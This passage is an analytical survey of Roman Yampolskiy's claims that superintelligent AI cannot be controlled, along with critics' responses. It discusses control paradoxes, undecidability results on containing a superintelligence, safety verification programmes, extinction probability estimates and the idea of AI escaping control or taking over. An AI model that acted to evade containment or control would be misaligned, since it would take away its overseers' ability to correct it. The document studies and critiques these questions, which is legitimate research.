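Yampolskiy argues that none of these can provide both safety and control "with 100% certainty". He challenges explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". If an AI obeys the order "Disobey!", it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has not followed the order. Either way, it is not under complete explicit control.

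The paradox shows that no agent can satisfy every literal order, a much weaker result than showing that the agent is dangerous. A car harms nobody by ignoring "Disobey!" if it still stops when told to. Its designers could also limit it to simple orders, such as "stop" and "turn left", that cannot refer to themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the same proof applies to controlling a human being, or even oneself, and say that it holds only "under degenerate conditions". The example of the car stopped on the highway is a better argument against explicit control, because there obeying the order creates the danger.

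Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control responds to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy replies that such an AI would serve an improved humanity instead of the present one. People today might reject the improved version's values, so the AI would have to change or replace them. The improved version might also decide that nobody should be born. More generally, he argues that an AI advisor would not be very useful if it shared our values and would be unsafe if it didn't.

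Yampolskiy is right that people who delegate every decision are no longer in control. But an advisor can share people's values and still be useful because it knows more about how to achieve them, as a good doctor does. His comparison with babies also supports this, since they are much safer with parents than without, although they are not in charge. He acknowledges that losing control to AI is not necessarily an existential risk. His objection to a benevolent guardian is therefore partly about freedom, and people who care mainly about survival may not share it.

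He says much less about implicit and aligned control, although he says researchers investigate aligning AI with human values more than any other approach. In his view, both kinds of control mix the two extremes, trading control against safety and guaranteeing neither. His graph shows control falling and autonomy rising as AI becomes more capable, but the curves are not based on data. He concedes that at some balance point a system could be "very beneficial" and pose only a limited risk, and he does not show that this risk would have to be unacceptable. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that implicit, aligned and delegated control all need more research.

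### Limits from other fields

The 2020 paper also collects limits from 13 other fields, including economics, physics and astronomy. Yampolskiy reasons that if controlling AI requires solving a problem known to be unsolvable, nobody can control AI. He uses a theorem from control theory, proved by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Since people cannot model a superintelligence, he concludes that they cannot regulate one. He also uses Arrow's theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, no voting system can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions, which is an obstacle to aligning an AI with everybody at once.

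These theorems rule out perfect solutions, so Yampolskiy still has to show that AI control needs a perfect one. As Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without modelling the air currents, and countries hold elections despite Arrow's theorem.

The evidence is also selective. Yampolskiy writes that he was "forced to cherry-pick quotes" because he could not reproduce whole papers, and he urges readers to consult the originals. Many of the quotations are opinions, some from blogs, so a long list of them is weaker support than it might seem.

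### Undecidability and guaranteed safety

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as safety. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used similar reasoning for a theorem about containment, which appeared in a journal in 2021. If a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people, it could also be used to tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The method would be to write a second program that runs the first in isolation and then harms people, so that the second does harm only if the first stops. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a superintelligence when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, so they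 conclude that nobody can compute a solution.

That definition excludes a cautious container, which lets through only programs proven safe and blocks some harmless ones too. The theorem does not prevent a developer from designing a particular program so that people can verify it.

The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as a comparison, illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols before stopping as any program of its size can. No algorithm can identify all busy beavers, and in 2016 nobody knew whether the best five-state program found by then was one. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that it was.

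Alfonseca and colleagues do not think verification will help with superintelligence, because it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence that could help with epidemics or poverty would have to take the state of the world as its input. Yampolskiy, by contrast, accepts that people could in theory design a safe program, but expects the first AGI to be more or less arbitrary because so few of its builders will care about safety. A leading machine learning conference might have 10,000 attendees and only 100 at its safety workshop. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, he calculates, they would have only about a 9 per cent chance of building the first AGI.

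Conference attendance is a crude measure of who will build AGI. More importantly, a carelessly built AI is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying it. Large neural networks are hard to verify because of their size and because people struggle to define safe behaviour precisely, but these are practical obstacles that research might reduce.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a research programme that aims to guarantee that AI is safe. Its authors want developers of AI above certain risk or capability thresholds to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in its safety, as other safety-critical industries must. Their approach requires a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against both.

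Like the programme, Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who want to build advanced AI, but he asks for certainty where the programme asks for high confidence. His more serious objection is that a proof about a model may fail in the real world. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observed that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant if physicists revised their theories. Undecidability theorems do not establish how accurate a model safety requires, or whether people can build one.

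### How small risks accumulate

When the podcast's host, Lucas Perry, suggested that very high confidence might be enough instead of certainty, Yampolskiy replied that a system making a billion decisions a minute would be guaranteed to fail on its first day. He considered that unacceptable if humanity could be lost as a result.

At Yampolskiy's rate, a billion decisions would take a minute. If each decision has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent.

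The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that their probability stays constant. To conclude that a failure would lead to the loss of humanity, he must also assume that a single failure can be catastrophic and that nobody can catch or reverse it in time. An AI's failures may well share a cause, such as one flaw in its goals. In the extreme case, where either every decision fails or none does, the chance of any failure stays at one in a billion, however many decisions the AI makes.

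Most failures would also be minor. If only one in a million led to catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be about one in a million per minute, which still adds up to about 41 per cent over a year. Yampolskiy is right that a failure rate can look tiny and still be far too high for a system that acts so often. This is a strong argument for much lower failure rates, independent safeguards and ways to undo mistakes, but it does not show that every level of risk is too high.

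### The survey and the 2024 book

Brcic and Yampolskiy reach a more moderate conclusion than Yampolskiy alone. They hold that complete guarantees of safety are impossible, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy concludes that no design for a controlled superintelligence exists, although he says near the beginning that nobody knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence". His recommendations fit the moderate conclusion better. He calls for more work on "safer AI", which reduces risk without removing it, and suggests combining powerful but narrow systems instead of building one that can do everything.

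His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, collects most of this work, along with his earlier writing on pathways to danger and AI failures. It also covers whether anyone could own an advanced AI and why some people are sceptical about AI risk. Its main new argument is that these limits are cumulative, so people who cannot fully verify, predict or understand a system have few ways left to control it.

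The cumulative case is more persuasive than the "Disobey!" paradox because it does not depend on any one proof. But people already have useful control over companies and economies that they only partly understand, so the case depends on how large the gaps in understanding become. The impossibility proofs do not measure those gaps. They also do not give a probability of disaster, so Yampolskiy's public estimate of a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction needs other support.

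## Public warnings and their reception, 2015–2026

For most of the 2010s Yampolskiy made his case against superintelligence in academic papers and books, including *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach* (2015). From 2023 he also called for political action. In March of that year he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. It asked laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

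That September he addressed a committee of the Kentucky legislature. His slides, titled *Future with AI*, identified him as director of the Cyber Security Lab but noted that he was speaking "as a Kentuckian" and not for his employer. He asked whether the control problem was solvable, partially solvable, unsolvable or undecidable, and listed what control would require, such as the ability to explain, predict and verify a system's behaviour. The slides contain no proposal for a law and end with quotations from Alan Turing, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others under the heading "Uncontrollable". Hawking's does not fit the heading, since he said only that AI's long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it.

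In 2024 Yampolskiy told UofL News that nobody should develop superintelligence until someone could demonstrate a safety mechanism that works at any level of intelligence. In the meantime, he said, people could get most of the benefits from narrow AI, systems designed for one task such as developing a drug or driving a car. He encouraged readers to slow the industry down by not paying for AI subscriptions and by insisting on red tape, even if it is pointless, because it moves money from computing to lawyers. In the same interview he said that students who refuse to use today's AI will become obsolete, which suggests one reason few people would join a boycott.

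Yampolskiy made the proposal more precise in a June 2024 interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. He said a pause should last, however long it takes, until developers can explain everything about how a system works, predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, and control it. He believes this is impossible, which would make the pause a permanent ban.

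In June 2026 Yampolskiy still supported a moratorium on some superintelligence research until adequate safety measures existed, according to VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*. By September he had dropped the condition. "A pause is not enough," he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). "It has to be a permanent ban." The two positions are close, because he does not think anyone can meet the condition, but only the moratorium would allow the research to resume if someone found a method of control.

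A permanent ban must also never fail, which is the weakness Yampolskiy finds in other safety measures. He told Fridman that regulation will not help once people can train a dangerous system on a desktop computer, but he supports it because it gains time. It is also unclear which systems his ban would cover. He called GPT-4 "well beyond narrow AI", so a rule that allowed only narrow systems would prohibit the products he advises students to use.

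### The 99.9 per cent estimate

The best-known figure in Yampolskiy's public warnings is a 99.9 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a hundred years. The wording comes from Ana Altchek's Business Insider article *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out*. She attributed the estimate to Yampolskiy's interview with Fridman.

In his introduction to the interview, Fridman said that Yampolskiy put the probability of superintelligent AI destroying human civilisation at 99.99 per cent, with "many more nines". Yampolskiy did not give that number in the interview. When Fridman asked him how likely this outcome was, Yampolskiy asked for a time period, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that control would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He said Fridman was really asking about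 the chance of creating the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, and keeping it free of bugs for a century. When Yampolskiy mentions 99.9 per cent, he is talking about how close verification could come to certainty.

TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave a different figure, 99.999999 per cent, in April 2024, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave 99.99 per cent. At 99.9 per cent humanity has one chance in a thousand of surviving, and at 99.999999 per cent it has one in a hundred million. Nothing in Yampolskiy's argument supports one figure over another, so they are best read as meaning "almost certainly".

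What he did tell Fridman was that he saw no good long-term outcome for humanity if people create general superintelligence. Several steps separate that from near-certain extinction within a century:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence early enough for the rest to happen in time.
2. Imperfect control leads to an actual failure.
3. The failure threatens people everywhere.
4. Nobody stops or reverses it.
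5. It kills everyone, leaving no survivors.

If each of the five steps had a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, their combined probability would be 59 per cent. The steps would have to average about 99.98 per cent each for the combined probability to reach 99.9 per cent.

Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments mostly support the second step. For the fourth, he points out that a bank can replace a stolen credit card but nobody can replace humanity. His support for the third and fifth is weaker. He said that whenever a technologically advanced civilisation visited a more primitive one, the result was genocide, "every single time". That is false. Japan, for example, industrialised after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. Even conquests that killed most of a population often left survivors. He also describes futures that may be terrible but stop short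 of extinction, in which people are either safe but powerless, like animals in a zoo, or without a purpose because machines do everything better.

Yampolskiy's claim that people cannot predict a smarter system makes his extinction estimate harder to defend. When Fridman asked how AI might kill everyone, Yampolskiy answered that squirrels could never imagine the methods humans might use against them. People can predict the result of a chess game without knowing the moves, but they know that the opponent wants to win. To be nearly certain of extinction, Yampolskiy needs an argument about what a superintelligence would want. In 2012, he and Fox argued that an AI indifferent to people would compete with them for matter and energy. The extinction estimate depends more on that argument than on the later proofs.

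Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events and that breaking any link would prevent the disaster. In their 2023 survey of objections, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Vemir Michael Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI already does harm and will become more dangerous as it grows more complex. This does not answer Shermer, who was talking about the end of the world. A better reply would be that many organisations may build superintelligence, so there could be many chances for the whole chain to occur. That would raise the odds considerably if the systems had different faults, but much less if superintelligent systems generally had no reason to kill people.

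### Other estimates and other time spans

Other people's estimates are hard to compare with Yampolskiy's because they refer to different outcomes and periods. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported one of the more recent figures, the personal estimate of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. The table also includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

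| Whose estimate | Probability | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, as reported by Altchek | 99.9% | Extinction | 100 years |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | Extinction | 10 years |
| Hinton, in TechRadar | 10% | Extinction | 20 years |
| Amodei, in Axios | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None stated |
| Survey of 2,700 AI researchers, in Altchek | 5% | Extinction | None stated |
| LeCun, in TechRadar | Below 0.01% | AI takeover or destruction of humanity | None stated |

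If the risk stayed constant, 10 per cent per decade would come to about 65 per cent over a century, and 99.9 per cent per century would mean about 50 per cent per decade. On that assumption, Hubinger's estimate is closer to Yampolskiy's than it looks. But the risk may well be concentrated in the years when superintelligence first appears. If people get through those years safely, they could face much less danger afterwards, and Hubinger's 10 per cent might be most of the total.

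Yampolskiy's case for caution does not depend on such a high estimate. He told Fridman that even a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about AI was too much when all of humanity was at stake. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate has a strong reason to demand evidence of safety before developers go further. A permanent ban is harder to justify because it assumes that no such evidence will ever be good enough.

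### Ninety-nine per cent unemployment

In 2025 Yampolskiy said that AI could leave 99 per cent of workers unemployed by 2030. As worded, this is a forecast about actual jobs, but the dates behind it seem to concern what machines will be able to do. According to Coconote's *Timelines and Risks of Advanced AI* (2025), machine-made notes on one of his interviews, he expected AGI by 2027 and, by 2030, humanoid robots that could compete with people at most physical tasks. He had told Fridman a year earlier that "we're losing all jobs", but said of the timing only that the change would take a single generation.

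Even if both technical predictions came true, employers would still have to buy the machines, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, and some customers would prefer a person. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They disagree with Yampolskiy's timetable even though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

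The date makes the forecast even harder to meet. For 99 per cent of all jobs to disappear between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, employment would have to fall by an average of about 68 per cent a year. Job losses could accelerate once machines can do whole jobs instead of parts of them. But people who lose one job can often find another, and the forecast requires that almost nobody does.

### How Yampolskiy sorts his critics

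Yampolskiy began using the term "AI risk denier" in 2015. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts objections to AI risk into six groups:

| Group | An objection he includes |
|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far away to worry about |
| Technical | People can always turn the machine off |
| AI safety | Nobody can do useful safety research yet |
| Ethical | Smarter beings deserve to win |
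| Biased | Most AI researchers are not worried |
| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent the problems |

Yampolskiy also classifies the sceptics. He says some lack expertise, some are experts in AI but not in its safety, and some are sceptics by profession. Others have not read the literature or know only its weaker arguments, and many have careers that depend on AI. These categories may explain why people are sceptical, but they do not show that the sceptics are wrong. He also applies the test of expertise unevenly. He complained that debates about AI safety give weight to outsiders, whereas people discussing cancer ignore business executives, yet two years later he quoted Musk to Kentucky's legislators.

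Yampolskiy compares denial of AI risk with denial of climate change, and defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". This consensus is largely among AI safety researchers, many of whom joined the field because they were already worried. He concedes that "skepticism" is a fairer word than "denial" for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. He uses a third term, "AI safety skeptic", for people who accept the risk but doubt that safe AI is possible, a description that fits him well.

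The longer survey of 2023 groups objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that they are mistaken. One objection came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who in 2019 gave a 90 per cent chance that things would go well by default. Shah expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before failing in ways that could cause extinction, and thought people would learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that this is not necessarily true and that preparing for the worst is prudent. That is a good reason to do safety research, but it does not make the worst case likely. Yampolskiy gave Fridman a stronger answer, that small accidents work like vaccines because people see that they have survived one and carry on as before.

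### Attention and agreement

Yampolskiy told UofL News that top scientists and Nobel laureates agreed with "our message", and pointed to a statement they had signed calling AI risk a global priority. People can sign such a statement without believing that AI control is impossible, and many researchers who share his worry are less certain than he is.

MIRI comes closest to Yampolskiy's pessimism. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, but this leaves open whether people could do it safely with more time. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. According to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving thinks AI companies' plans for aligning it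 might work but lack compelling evidence. Even some opponents of superintelligence avoid Yampolskiy's language. In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute in support of its campaign, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the ordinary sense.

Other researchers object to making extinction the central concern of AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. They warn that equating AI safety with preventing extinction may exclude researchers with other concerns and turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. Their review left out most preprints and all online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, so it is not a fair measure of how many researchers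 share Yampolskiy's concern.

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that such warnings leave the hazard undefined. He treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and argues that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard. Benthall was not writing about Yampolskiy, but the criticism applies to Yampolskiy's warnings, since Yampolskiy declines on principle to say how a superintelligence would kill people. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacks technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Yampolskiy would agree with much of that, because he thinks nobody can make it safe and that companies can choose not to build it.

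LeCun has argued with Yampolskiy directly on Facebook. In a post that Fridman read out, LeCun reasoned that people build AI and therefore control its risks. Yampolskiy replied that this was true when programmers wrote every rule by hand, but that developers now train a model first and may need years to discover what it can do. Building AI therefore does not guarantee control over it, though developers might still learn to control what they build.

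Scholars have engaged much less with Yampolskiy's public warnings. UofL News lists him among the world's top 2 per cent of cited researchers, but researchers can cite work they disagree with, and many of his publications are on biometrics. Detailed scholarly reviews of his 2015 and 2024 books are hard to find. The closest published examination of his impossibility arguments is probably the survey he wrote with Brcic.

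The press has given Yampolskiy far more attention, most of it focused on the extinction figure. Headlines tend to omit that the figure depends on somebody first building a superintelligence. Podcasts also overstate the proofs. The episode description for The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods* calls safe superintelligence "a mathematical impossibility". In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* attributed the estimate to "a recent podcast appearance" and gave much the same reasoning Altchek had reported more than two years earlier.
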